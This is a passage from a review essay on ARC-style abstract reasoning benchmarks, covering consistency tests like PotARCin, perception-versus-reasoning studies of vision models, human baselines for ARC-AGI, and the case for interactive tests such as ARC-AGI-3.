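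A more important question is whether different uses reveal failures that repeating the same use would miss. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed all five uses. Trying each of the five uses once exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, while trying a single use five times did so 20.2% of the time. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it depends heavily on the generation test. Without that test, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of what PotARCin detects on these tasks is therefore unreliability that repeating a single use would also reveal.

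A further experiment on the same 20 tasks supports this reading. GPT-5.4 was given ten fresh versions of the whole test and passed 70% of them on average, but it passed all ten on only five tasks. None of the programs it had written changed from passing to failing, even after up to 10,000 additional examples. The model was therefore less dependable when it had to apply a rule itself than when it had put the rule into working code.

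### Contradicting a correct rule

When a model's program was right on the demonstrations and the original test input, Beger and colleagues also compared the program with the model's answers to the classification, generation and inversion tests. When such an answer was wrong, the program agreed with it only 21.1% of the time on ARC-AGI-1 and 17.1% on P-ARC. They conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly.

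That percentage is a poor measure of how often it happens. The output of a program that is right in general can never match a wrong answer, so low agreement is close to guaranteed. A more useful measure is how often a model went wrong after writing a correct program, which we can calculate from the published counts for all five models together.

| Use | Wrong on ARC-AGI-1 | Wrong on P-ARC | ARC-AGI-1 errors that fit the model's own program |
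|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a single pair | 7% | 19% | 5% |
| Generating a pair | 16% | 40% | 37% |
| Inverting an output | 10% | 30% | 52% |

On the familiar tasks, models that could define a rule could usually use it too. On the new tasks they failed to do so much more often, though the P-ARC figures for generation and inversion come from only 128 cases each. These failures are real, since a programmer who had just written code to paint the tallest bar red would rarely produce a wrong example of it. But the models wrote their programs in a different session and couldn't consult them. They may have found the right rule in one session and missed it in the next, rather than known the rule and been unable to use it.

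The last column of the table suggests another explanation. About half of the wrong inversions and over a third of the wrong examples on ARC-AGI-1 fit the program that the model had written and failed only the official verifier.

### Other rules that fit

A few demonstrations rarely determine a rule completely. This is a bigger problem for PotARCin than for ordinary ARC, because a pair that PotARCin counts as invalid may be valid under another rule that fits the demonstrations. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) gives an example in which blue lines extend across the grid and some red boxes turn blue. A box might change only when a line goes through it, or whenever a line touches it. Under pass@2, a solver can submit an answer for each rule, but in PotARCin's classification test it would have to guess which rule the verifier uses.

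When several rules fit a task, test designers usually pick the most natural one. *ARCANA* (2026), another benchmark in ARC's style, chooses the reading closest to everyday concepts and treats any task with several valid outputs as a mistake to fix. Similarly, Beger and colleagues say that their classification test measures agreement with the intended rule but does not prove that no other rule fits.

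Their choice of generator greatly affects the results. When they checked the models' programs against the broader examples from RE-ARC, only about 3% passed. This supports their decision to stay close to the demonstrations and is also a good reason to doubt Lee and colleagues' very low figures for GPT-4o.

The hardest invalid pairs were those with wrong answers given by people. Models accepted between 8% and 31% of these on ARC-AGI-1, and between 47% and 71% on P-ARC. The ARC-AGI-1 answers are unlikely to follow a legitimate alternative rule often, because they come from the same collection that LeGris and colleagues analysed, and very few of the mistakes they could reproduce came from a rule that fit every demonstration. P-ARC's wrong answers came from the researchers' own team, so it is harder to rule out that many of them follow such a rule. MiniMax passed P-ARC's classification test on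 14% of the tasks, less than the 16% it would have got by calling every pair invalid.

### Effort, newer models and people

PotARCin asks several questions per task, so its designers generally limited costs by running the models at low reasoning effort. Effort can greatly affect scores on ARC puzzles. LeGris and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B solved 25% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks at low effort, 51% at medium and 72% at high. On PotARCin itself, Claude passed all five uses on 37.6% of the tasks with extended reasoning and 21.8% without it. More effort would probably have raised the other models' scores too, but it might not have closed the gap between their scores for drawing a grid and for passing all five uses, since they also drew the grids at low effort.

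ConceptARC-100 doesn't have this problem, because its models ran in reasoning mode with generous limits and the GPT-OSS models ran at high effort. But all of its models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Mondorf and colleagues chose them so that others could reproduce the results and because they needed access to the models' internal activity. Commercial models did better than these on ARC, so 23% is not a fair estimate of how often the best systems of the time would have solved all ten inputs.

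GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 have since overtaken the commercial models tested in PotARCin, and Qwen3.8-27B has succeeded the model that did best on ConceptARC-100. These newer models seem to have no published results on either benchmark. They may be far more consistent, but we couldn't tell that from a high score on output grids, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on grids and very differently on the five uses.

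Neither study measured how well people do on its tasks. Reviewers checked that ConceptARC-100's rules were clear, but nobody recorded how often a person gets all ten inputs right. For P-ARC, two or three members of the team usually tried each task, and the designers kept a task if at least one of them drew the right grid. No one took the other four tests or wrote a program.

People would not score 100%. LeGris and colleagues cite an estimate that the average person gets 59.9% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks right on the first attempt, well below the 84% to 89% of the three commercial models in PotARCin. Many people also can't program, and those who can program still make careless mistakes. The argument behind both benchmarks is that a person who has found a rule can go on using it. To test that, we need to know how often people who get the first grid right also succeed at the other uses.

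## Whether models fail at seeing or at reasoning

A model that gets the three-bar puzzle wrong may not have seen that one bar is taller than the others, or it may have seen this but failed to work out that height decides which bar turns red. Models usually receive ARC's grids as rows of numbers and KiVA's toys as pictures, so low scores on the two tests can have different causes.

The input format can make a large difference. Without Python, o3 solved most of ConceptARC from grids written as numbers but very little of it from pictures. Numbers don't remove every problem of perception, though. A model no longer has to tell red from orange, but it still has to work out which cells lie above which others.

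The two explanations, failure to see and failure to relate what one has seen, predict different results when researchers change the test:

| Change to the test | If the model can't see well | If the model can't relate what it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each picture with an exact description | Its score rises a lot | Its score hardly changes |
| Show each object or pair in a separate picture | Its score rises | Its score hardly changes |
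| Add similar-looking objects but keep the rule | Its score falls | Its score hardly changes |
| Make the rule harder but keep the pictures simple | Its score hardly changes | Its score falls |

### Describing first, reasoning second

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models describe each picture in isolation before trying to solve the puzzle. No description could therefore reveal a rule that depends on comparing pictures. A model then received the pictures and their descriptions, and had to find and apply the rule.

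Of the three tests, Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. In Bongard-LOGO, the model must sort a new drawing into one of two groups of computer-drawn shapes. In ACRE, the model gets six scenes in which objects may or may not make a board light up, and must predict what other combinations of objects would do. Descriptions raised GPT-4o's score from 8.05% to 20.13% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, where guessing would give about 50%. LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, went from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE.

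The researchers also read the models' reasoning on a sample of tasks and attributed each failure to the earliest step that had gone wrong. This table combines their categories into errors of perception and errors of reasoning:

| Test and solver | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o, pictures only | 39 | 5 | 6 |
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o, with its own descriptions | 24 | 13 | 13 |
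| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o, pictures only | 32 | 6 | 62 |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o, with its own descriptions | 13 | 14 | 73 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5, pictures only | 32 | 6 | 12 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5, with its own descriptions | 25 | 7 | 18 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5, with GPT-4o's descriptions | 0 | 9 | 41 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that roughly 80% of failures came from perception, but that figure depends on attributing each failure to its earliest mistake. A model that misread a grid might also have missed the rule if it had read the grid correctly, and the Mini-ARC results suggest that this was common. Descriptions removed 15 perception errors there but produced only seven more right answers, because reasoning errors rose by eight. If removing all 39 of the original perception errors had a proportional effect, GPT-4o would solve about 24 of the 50 tasks, four times as many as it solved from pictures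 alone but still fewer than half.

On ACRE, most of the difference between a weak model and a strong one came from perception. LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5% when GPT-4o described the scenes for it, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o scored by itself.

The method probably exaggerates the role of perception somewhat. The prompts directed the model's attention to features people notice, such as objects and their colours and shapes. A description like "three grey bars, 5, 3 and 2 cells tall" already includes the judgement that height matters. In ARC, grouping cells into objects is core knowledge the solver must bring, so these prompts supply part of what ARC is supposed to test. The extra stage also lets the model write out more of its working, which might help even if its perception were perfect.

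The study's title suggests that ARC may not test reasoning. That concern is fair for scores from pictures, but most published ARC scores come from grids written as numbers. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 were also already old when the study appeared.

### When the solver has to know where to look

Describing first works only if the solver can tell what to describe before it has any idea of the rule. This is often impossible in Bongard problems, where the solver must say what separates six pictures from six others. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of the "neck" of a shape. Someone describing one picture at a time would have little reason to mention a neck, but they notice it once they look for a difference between the two groups.

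*Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that perception is an active interpretation influenced by prior knowledge. If that is right, a failure to form a good hypothesis can look like a failure of perception in a two-stage test. The model could have seen the neck if a hypothesis had prompted it to look there.

*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024) compared vision models with people on these problems and found that the models did significantly worse. The models sometimes identified the concept that separated the two groups but frequently failed. We can't tell from this gap alone whether they failed at seeing or at reasoning.

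*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* uses a better design to tell the two failures apart. In one task, the models receive the correct rule and only have to sort the pictures by it. In the other, they have to find the rule. A model that can't sort pictures by "has a neck" is failing to see necks. If it sorts them correctly but never proposes the rule, it sees well enough but has trouble coming up with ideas.

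### The binding problem

Some errors that look like failures to reason may come from mixing up the features of different objects. Suppose a picture contains a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, and a model reports a yellow X. It has detected the right colours and shapes but combined them wrongly. Cognitive scientists call the task of keeping each object's features together the *binding problem*. People solve it by attending to one object at a time, and they make the same kind of mistake when they have to answer too quickly.

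In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested whether binding explains the failures of vision models. They gave GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 a search task from psychology. When the models had to find a green circle among red circles, they were always right, even with 50 other objects. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as the number grew. The green L shares its colour with the Ts and its shape with the other Ls, so the model has to know which colour goes with which letter.

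The models showed a similar limit in counting, where they were accurate up to about five objects and much worse from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. The binding account predicts this difference because similar objects are easier to confuse, whereas a simple limit on how many objects a model can take in would not. In another task, the models had to list every object in a scene, and errors increased with the number of trios like the X and the two triangles.

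The researchers then tried an analogy task closer to KiVA. The solver saw a pair of shapes and chose which of two other pairs had the same relations, for example the same shape but different colours. The three pairs appeared either together in a single picture or each in its own picture. Separating them should reduce confusion between objects without changing the analogy. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing on the analogy would score 50%.

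| Model | Analogy, one picture | Analogy, separate pictures | Naming the relations, one picture | Naming the relations, separate pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 91 | 99 | 80 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 100 | 88 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 99 |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56 | 60 | 84 | 89 |

As the binding account predicts, GPT-4V improved on both tasks when the pairs were shown separately. Its accuracy at listing all the objects' features rose from 85% to 100%. Its few wrong analogies evidently came mostly from misreading the picture.

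Gemini is the exception. It could list every feature in both conditions and name most of the relations, yet it barely beat chance on the analogy. Separating the pictures raised its score by only four points, well within the margin of error. Gemini's result therefore has little to do with a general difficulty with scenes of several objects, which Campbell and colleagues suggest may cause poor performance on visual analogies. Gemini seems to have had the information it needed but failed to compare the pairs.

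KiVA shows another limit of the binding explanation. Yiu and colleagues found that presenting the pictures separately helped o1 with colour, size and number, which fits that explanation, but not with rotation or reflection. A toy alone on a blank background has little to be confused with, so the difficulty with rotated and reflected toys must have another source.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) looks for the problem inside vision networks, many of which summarize the whole picture as a single list of numbers. It finds that this summary holds less than half of the information about which features belong together in a scene with several objects. A model relying only on the summary would have to guess the rest, but this matters less for a model that also uses the network's separate records of each part of the picture.

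Campbell and colleagues think training on more crowded scenes is a poor remedy. A network could avoid confusion by learning a separate representation for every combination, such as "yellow X", but then what it learned about yellow triangles would no longer help it with yellow Xs. Campbell and colleagues would rather have models examine objects one at a time, as people do.

### VARC and the assumptions of a vision network

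If seeing is a large part of ARC, a network designed for images should do well even without language. The paper *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* tests this idea with VARC, the small network that Mondorf and colleagues later retrained on ConceptARC-100. VARC works as follows:

1. It enlarges the input grid by a random whole number and places it at a random position on a canvas of 64×64 pixels. An eleventh colour fills the rest of the canvas.
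2. It cuts the canvas into 1,024 patches of 2×2 pixels and labels each patch with its row and column.
3. A *vision transformer*, a standard type of network for images, compares the patches with one another and predicts the colour of every pixel in the output. The task vector tells the network which rule to apply.
4. VARC first trains on the 400 public training tasks, with 1,000 extra examples of each from the RE-ARC generator.
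5. When it meets a new task, it does test-time training on the demonstrations, which takes about 70 seconds on one graphics processor.
6. It answers the test input from 510 random sizes and positions, and submits the two most common answers.

A single VARC network solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks. Combining it with a second, larger image network and running test-time training four times for each raised the score to 60.4%.

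The researchers also measured what each visual assumption contributed, by starting with a plain transformer and adding the assumptions one after another:

| Version of the network | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|
| Treats the grid's cells as one long line | 26.8% |
| Also knows each cell's row and column | 43.0% |
| Also reads patches that can span several cells | 45.4% |
| Also trains on grids at any position on the canvas | 48.3% |
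| Also trains on grids of different sizes | 54.5% |

Information about rows and columns made the largest difference. A language model that reads a grid as text starts out closer to the first version, because a cell and the one directly below it may be 30 numbers apart in the text. The model has to learn from training that the two are neighbours.

The three-bar puzzle shows how training on different sizes can help. In one demonstration, the bars are 5, 3 and 2 cells tall, and the rule "every bar of four or more cells turns red" fits. At double size, the bars are 10, 6 and 4 cells tall, and only the 10 turns red, so that rule fails. "The tallest bar turns red" fits both sizes, but so does "the leftmost bar turns red", which enlarging the puzzle can't rule out.

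VARC therefore gets part of its skill from assumptions that suit ARC, where most rules still work if we move or enlarge the grid. Chollet would count these assumptions as priors. But without the earlier training on other ARC tasks, the same network scored 26.4%, so about half of its full score came from that training.

The assumptions also helped much less on harder rules. VARC beat the Tiny Recursive Model, which has no canvas, by about ten points on ARC-AGI-1 but by only half a point on ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 8.3% and the combined version scored 11.1%. Not having trained on any ARC-AGI-2 tasks may have held VARC back, but the grids look the same in both benchmarks, and seeing them better does little to help a solver combine several rules.

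The VARC paper's title is therefore too strong. VARC shows that a network can solve many ARC puzzles as pictures, without words or programs, but not that language models failed at them because of poor vision, since the experiments didn't change what any language model could see. Models that read the grids as numbers have since solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, so a solver doesn't need a vision network's assumptions if it can learn the layout of a grid some other way.

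### Pictures that give models trouble and children none

ARC's flat coloured squares are easy to see. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that depend much more on visual perception. A solver may have to follow a tangled line to its end, find two identical figures in a crowd, or count the blocks in a stack when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, about 15 points ahead of GPT-5.2.

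The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to four groups of 20 children, aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. Because the test was so short and all the children came from one school, the exact age at which children overtake Gemini is uncertain. The adults' lead on the full test is much more reliable.

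GPT-5.2's results suggest that its main weakness was visual perception. It correctly answered 55% of the pattern questions, which require finding a rule such as a rotation, but only 27% of the questions about fine visual detail. Adults found both kinds easy. The comparison slightly overstates GPT-5.2's reasoning ability, because the pattern questions are multiple-choice, so guessing raises the score. Gemini's scores were closer, at 54% and 46%.

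Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that models turn a picture into something like words before reasoning about it, and lose whatever words can't express, such as the exact curve of a line. One of their experiments supports this. Training an open model to reason at greater length about such questions raised its overall score from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score fell slightly on following lines and paths, where words should help least.

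Models that answer by drawing, however, also fail at mazes. Chen and colleagues tested three image generators, and none traced a single maze correctly. The best of them, Nano Banana Pro, marked the right solution on 18.3% of a related set of questions. Drawings are scored more strictly than written answers, but a score of zero gives no sign that drawing removes the difficulty, as it should if words were the whole problem.

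Scores on BabyVision have risen much since January. NVIDIA lists a score of 85.7% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with access to Python, 36 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score and about eight below the adults'. With Python, a model can crop a picture, enlarge a detail or follow a line pixel by pixel, which is close to the one-object-at-a-time processing that Campbell and colleagues recommended. Kimi K3 may also see better than the older models, or have trained on similar puzzles. A score without Python would help separate these explanations.

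Tools have not removed the problem everywhere. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), recent models could run code and inspect images while working on 161 tasks about scientific pictures. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, solved 64% of the tasks on all three attempts. Models often gave wrong answers after examining a picture at length, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored nearly the same. The tasks also require interpreting scientific evidence, so some of these failures will not be perceptual.

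### Which explanation fits which models

In the 2023 and 2024 models that worked from pictures, poor perception accounts for much of the failure, and sometimes nearly all of it, as on ACRE. But it is not the only cause. GPT-4o made more reasoning errors on Mini-ARC once its perception improved, and Gemini Ultra 1.5 could name what was in the pictures but could not compare them.

The KiVA results are harder to attribute to either seeing or reasoning. The models still did badly at rotation and reflection after the researchers told them the rule, which suggests a problem with seeing, or at least with imagining a turned object. InternVL3.5 improved a lot on VISANALOG when it was told the edits. This suggests a problem with reasoning, although the model may instead have been unable to see the edits, since being told them also spared it from comparing the demonstration pictures.

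When a model receives grids as exact numbers, its failures can't come from misreading an image. GPT-4's low scores on ConceptARC in 2023, the steep drop in scores from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and the shortcuts o3 took when it worked from numbers are therefore much better evidence of weak reasoning than failures on images are. Some of GPT-4's errors, however, may have come from losing track of rows and columns.

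The leading models of late 2026 fail few of ARC's static puzzles when the grids are given as numbers. We don't know whether this is also true when the grids are given as images. A direct test would repeat Beger and colleagues' comparison on GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, giving the model the same ARC-AGI-2 tasks as numbers and as images, with and without Python, and asking it to state the rule each time.

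## How people do and what counts as human level

GPT-6.2 solves 95.8% of ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks. Published human scores range from about 53% to 100%, so GPT-6.2 is either far above human level or slightly below it, depending on which figure we use. The three benchmarks' designers all say that people find the puzzles easy. Adults made almost no mistakes on KiVA, but the evidence is more mixed for the grid puzzles in ARC and ConceptARC.

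### The average person and the group

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks to 1,729 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Most people got five random tasks, and ten to twelve people on average tried each task. They had three attempts per task and learned after each one whether it was right. Participants earned $10 and could earn a $1 bonus for solving and describing one randomly chosen task.

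In this table, "average" is the average success rate per task, and "anyone" is the share of tasks that at least one person solved, both in percent.

| Attempts allowed | Training tasks: average | Training tasks: anyone | Evaluation tasks: average | Evaluation tasks: anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9 | 96.8 | 47.8 | 95.8 |
| Two | 72.6 | 98.5 | 60.2 | 97.8 |
| Three | 76.2 | 98.8 | 64.2 | 98.8 |

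Human level on the evaluation tasks could therefore be anything from 48% to 99%. VARC, the small vision network, scored 60.4% on them with two attempts, level with the average person but 37 points below the group.

LeGris and colleagues also compared people with Ryan Greenblatt's program-writing GPT-4o system. They found 225 evaluation tasks that only people solved and two that only the system solved. But about ten people tried each task, and it counted as solved by people if any one of them succeeded. The gap was smaller for the average person, who scored 60% to the system's 42%.

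Individual results also varied widely. On the evaluation tasks, 34% of participants solved every task they tried and 17% solved none. If everyone had the same 64% chance on each of five tasks, only about 11% would solve them all and fewer than 1% would solve none. Some of the spread comes from people who quit after a task or two. A quarter of those given evaluation tasks left early, and the true average could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how they would have done on the remaining tasks.

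Human scores also depend on how participants are recruited. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same 75 ARC training tasks, with three attempts at each. Forty people recruited from a university job board and supervised over Zoom averaged about 90%. A group of 220 Mechanical Turk workers averaged about 80%, even after the researchers dropped 13 people who solved ten tasks or fewer. The Mechanical Turk workers had to switch screens to see the demonstrations, so the interface may explain part of the gap.

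### Two testers and a panel of 407

The human scores ARC Prize cites are higher. Chollet and colleagues report that two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks and between them solved every task. Chollet and colleagues also say the private tasks are generally harder than the public evaluation tasks, so these two were far better at ARC than H-ARC's average participant. Their scores show that one person can solve nearly the whole set, which H-ARC couldn't show because it gave each person five tasks.

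For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public in San Diego. They worked in 90-minute sessions and earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task they solved. Occupation, programming experience and mathematical background were not clearly related to success, which supports the claim that the puzzles require no special knowledge.

A candidate task could enter the evaluation sets only if at least two people each solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. About a third of the candidate tasks had several test inputs, so a person could count towards this minimum without solving the whole task.

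ARC Prize's human score of 100% comes from this rule. The organisers left out tasks that did not meet it, so the score could hardly have been lower. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* mentions a leftover collection of very difficult tasks that might be the basis for a harder benchmark.

The rule is a sensible check that a puzzle isn't broken, but it is weak evidence of how well typical people do. If ten people each have an independent 50% chance on every task, about 99% of the tasks will have at least two solvers. Very hard tasks can also pass by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task and nine people try, there is a 26% chance that two or more will succeed.

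For a fair comparison, a group of people should be measured against a group of models. On ConceptARC, o3 alone stated the intended rule for 86% of the test inputs across its text runs. Beger and colleagues found that pooling three models raised this to 94.6%, much closer to the 99% that people reached as a group.

The figures for ARC-AGI-2 differ because they count different things:

| Human score | What it measures |
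|---|---|
| 100% | Evaluation tasks that at least two people solved, at least in part |
| 75% | Success rate averaged by task, after selection |
| 66% | Share of attempted test inputs that people solved, after selection |
| 62% | The same share for all candidates, including rejected ones |
| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the semi-private tasks |

The last figure comes from the LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Its author read from a chart that about 4.8 people had solved the average semi-private task, then divided by the nine or ten people who, according to ARC Prize, had tried it. The resulting figure may be too low. Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts at 1,848 candidate test inputs, or about 7.3 each. If the semi-private tasks also averaged 7.3 attempts, the figure would be about 66%.

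The testing conditions probably lowered the average as well. People had limited time and earned money for each task they solved, which gave them a reason to skip hard puzzles, and any puzzle they looked at for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. GPT-6.2 scores well above all of these averages, but averages can't show whether it is better than the best people. The post's author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the 120 semi-private tasks.

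Estimates of speed also vary. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task, but the average in San Diego was 2.7 minutes. H-ARC's participants took over four minutes per attempt on the training tasks and nearly seven on the evaluation tasks, including drawing time. ARC-AGI-2 tasks may still take much longer than ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but we would need to time the same people on both sets to know.

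### One attempt or three

ConceptARC has two human averages, 91% with three attempts and 73% with one. H-ARC suggests that the extra attempts explain most of this gap, because going from one attempt to three raised its own averages by 16 points on both sets.

Whether o3 reached human level depends on which human figure it is compared with. With one attempt, it scored 77.1% on the text version, above the 73% people scored on their first attempt but well below the 91% they scored within three. The choice also matters for the concept "count", on which o3 scored 80% with Python, while people scored 61% on their first attempt and 88% within three. On "clean up", o3's 47% was far behind by either standard, since people scored 89% on their first attempt alone. Because o3 had only one attempt, the first-attempt figures are the right comparison.

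Allowing two attempts can help people and AI systems in different ways. In H-ARC, a second attempt raised people's average score by more than 12 points, compared with 3.5 for the GPT-4o system. LeGris and colleagues see this as evidence that people are better at correcting themselves. But part of the difference may come from feedback, because people knew their first answer was wrong before they tried again, whereas the system chose its answers by a vote among programs it had already written.

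### What people get wrong

About 70% of people's wrong grids in H-ARC had the right height and width. In those grids, the number of edits needed to reach the right answer averaged 19% of the grid's size. The average was also 19% for the GPT-4o system and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so near misses are not unique to people.

The wrong grids from people and machines differed by 25%, and LeGris and colleagues conclude that the two make substantially different errors. This is probably right, but some of their mistakes seem to have overlapped, since we would expect a difference of up to about 38% if none had.

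Ahn and colleagues found that people who got a puzzle wrong often produced the same wrong grid, even when they had drawn it in different ways. This suggests that they had misread the puzzle in the same way rather than made random slips.

H-ARC's participants also described their rules in words. According to Beger and colleagues, LeGris and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify tasks from these descriptions, and their analysis showed that people relied on ideas about objects, geometry and number, as ARC's design assumes.

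### Whether models make children's mistakes

*Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2024) compared models' mistakes with those of children and adults on 16 small puzzles written for the study, each with one demonstration. Eight used 3×3 grids and simple ideas such as colour and position. The other eight used 5×5 grids and ideas from ConceptARC.

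Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 3 to 76, solved the puzzles on tablets. The models were mostly open ones available in early 2024, plus three of OpenAI's GPT models, and they received the grids as numbers. Everyone had one attempt. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Puzzles | Ages 3–5 | Ages 6–8 | Ages 9–11 | Ages 12 and over | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 grids | 17.2 | 49.8 | 73.9 | 80.4 | 33.2 |
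| 5×5 grids | Not reported | 56.2 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 11.9 |

Children aged 9 to 11 did better than the older group on the larger grids, but only 88 people took that set, and parents sometimes helped their children.

Two raters, who didn't know whether an answer came from a person or a model, sorted the wrong answers into four types:

- Copy errors repeat one of the puzzle's grids, wholly or mostly.
- Concept errors apply the right idea incorrectly, for example by moving a cell too far.
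- Matrix errors combine the grids cell by cell, for example by including every coloured cell from all three. In one puzzle, some models seem to have subtracted one colour's code from another's.
- Other errors fit none of these patterns.

Copying was the most common mistake among children under nine and became much rarer in the older groups. It was also common among models. People often made concept errors, which were rare in models, while matrix errors were more typical of models. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the models were in the early stages of learning to solve visual analogies, though they deviated in some ways from human development.

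The resemblance to young children is weak evidence for this, because copying is an easy response for any solver that doesn't know the rule. The GPT models, which were among the best, rarely copied. In H-ARC, copies made up about 10% of adults' wrong answers, but only 3.5% of the GPT-4o system's and 1.6% of Claude's.

Matrix errors are better evidence that the models worked differently from people, although the number format may have encouraged arithmetic. Opiełka and colleagues doubt that the format fully explains these errors, because GPT-4V made many of them even though it received a picture of the puzzle along with the numbers. But it could still have done arithmetic on the numbers.

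Two of the larger puzzles could be solved either by using inside and outside or by deleting particular rows or columns. People used inside and outside in 115 of their 141 correct answers, and models did so in one of their seven. Seven answers are too few to rely on, but Beger and colleagues later found a similar contrast in the rules that stronger models stated. No one seems to have repeated the museum study with reasoning models.

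### Whether the comparison is fair

People see the tasks as pictures, while models usually get numbers. People also draw their answers in an editor with buttons for copying the input or resizing the grid. Researchers pay them, teach them to use the editor and often exclude those who don't seem to be trying. As Moskvichev and colleagues point out, people also have a highly evolved visual system and core knowledge, whereas models have an enormous amount of training data and computing power.

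One defense of the comparison is that each solver gets the puzzle in a form it can handle. Making people read rows of digits, or giving a model pictures it can't see clearly, would be a poor test of whether they can find a rule. Excluding careless participants is also reasonable, because their scores don't reflect what they can do. And every adult brings experience to the test, so a model's general training could be seen as a counterpart to a person's childhood and evolutionary history.

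This argument is weaker for practice on the puzzles themselves. H-ARC's participants solved one tutorial puzzle first, whereas NVARC's model had trained on millions of samples. Growing up among toys and pictures may teach people about objects and symmetry, but it doesn't give them practice on ARC puzzles.

We don't know how well people would do after comparable preparation. As participants worked through the 75 tasks in the study by Ahn and colleagues, they began drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate. A couple of hours' practice may therefore add little, though tiredness could have hidden some learning.

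Computing power is also hard to compare with human effort. ARC Prize uses cost because it considers this the most direct comparison between people and AI. At the San Diego rates, people cost roughly $12 per solved test input, most of which paid them for attending. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task, or about $3.60 per solved task. These figures compare wages with the price of computing and leave out the cost of training the model or raising the person.

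Comparing people with models is therefore fair enough for finding out which solve more puzzles, provided both get the same number of attempts and the same feedback, but much less suitable for finding out which learn more efficiently. For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers gave people and models the same instructions and told neither that they were taking an ARC test, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. This removes one source of unfairness, but it can't equalise what people and models had learned beforehand.

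## Whether learning efficiency can be measured without interaction

In an ARC puzzle, every solver gets the same few demonstrations and can't ask for more. The score shows whether that evidence was enough, but not how much the solver would have looked for or whether it would have looked for the right evidence. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, therefore replaces the puzzles with small games. Players have to discover the rules for themselves, and they score higher if they need fewer actions.

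### Choosing what to look at

Suppose a solver has seen both demonstrations of the three-bar puzzle and can't decide whether the rule is "tallest" or "leftmost". If it could submit one set of bars and see the output, heights of 2, 5 and 3 would distinguish the two rules. Heights of 6, 2 and 4 would not, because the leftmost bar is also the tallest. Knowing which bars to submit is part of learning efficiently, and a static puzzle doesn't test it.

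The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that information in the real world usually has to be sought out. Its benchmark is meant to test exploring, modelling how the environment behaves, working out what to aim for, and planning how to get there. Static puzzles mainly test modelling. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues even equated efficient use of actions with learning efficiency.

The case for static puzzles is that they isolate inference. If a model fails one, poor exploration can't be the reason, because the puzzle requires no exploration. A failure in a game could come from a weakness in any of the four abilities, or in perception or memory. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on ARC-AGI-3, whereas the foundation says perception isn't what limits the leading models. Players' actions also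 affect what evidence they see, so two players who reach the same level may have seen different things, which makes it hard to tell who reasons better from the evidence they had.

Static puzzles can measure how efficiently a solver learns from evidence that someone else has chosen. Researchers can vary the number of demonstrations and see how many the solver needs, as Mondorf and colleagues did when they retrained VARC with 24 demonstrations instead of three. Measuring how well a solver chooses its own evidence requires interaction, but the interaction could be much simpler than a game. A test that let solvers pick their own bars and counted their questions would be enough, and it wouldn't require them to plan or remember long routes.

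### Games without instructions

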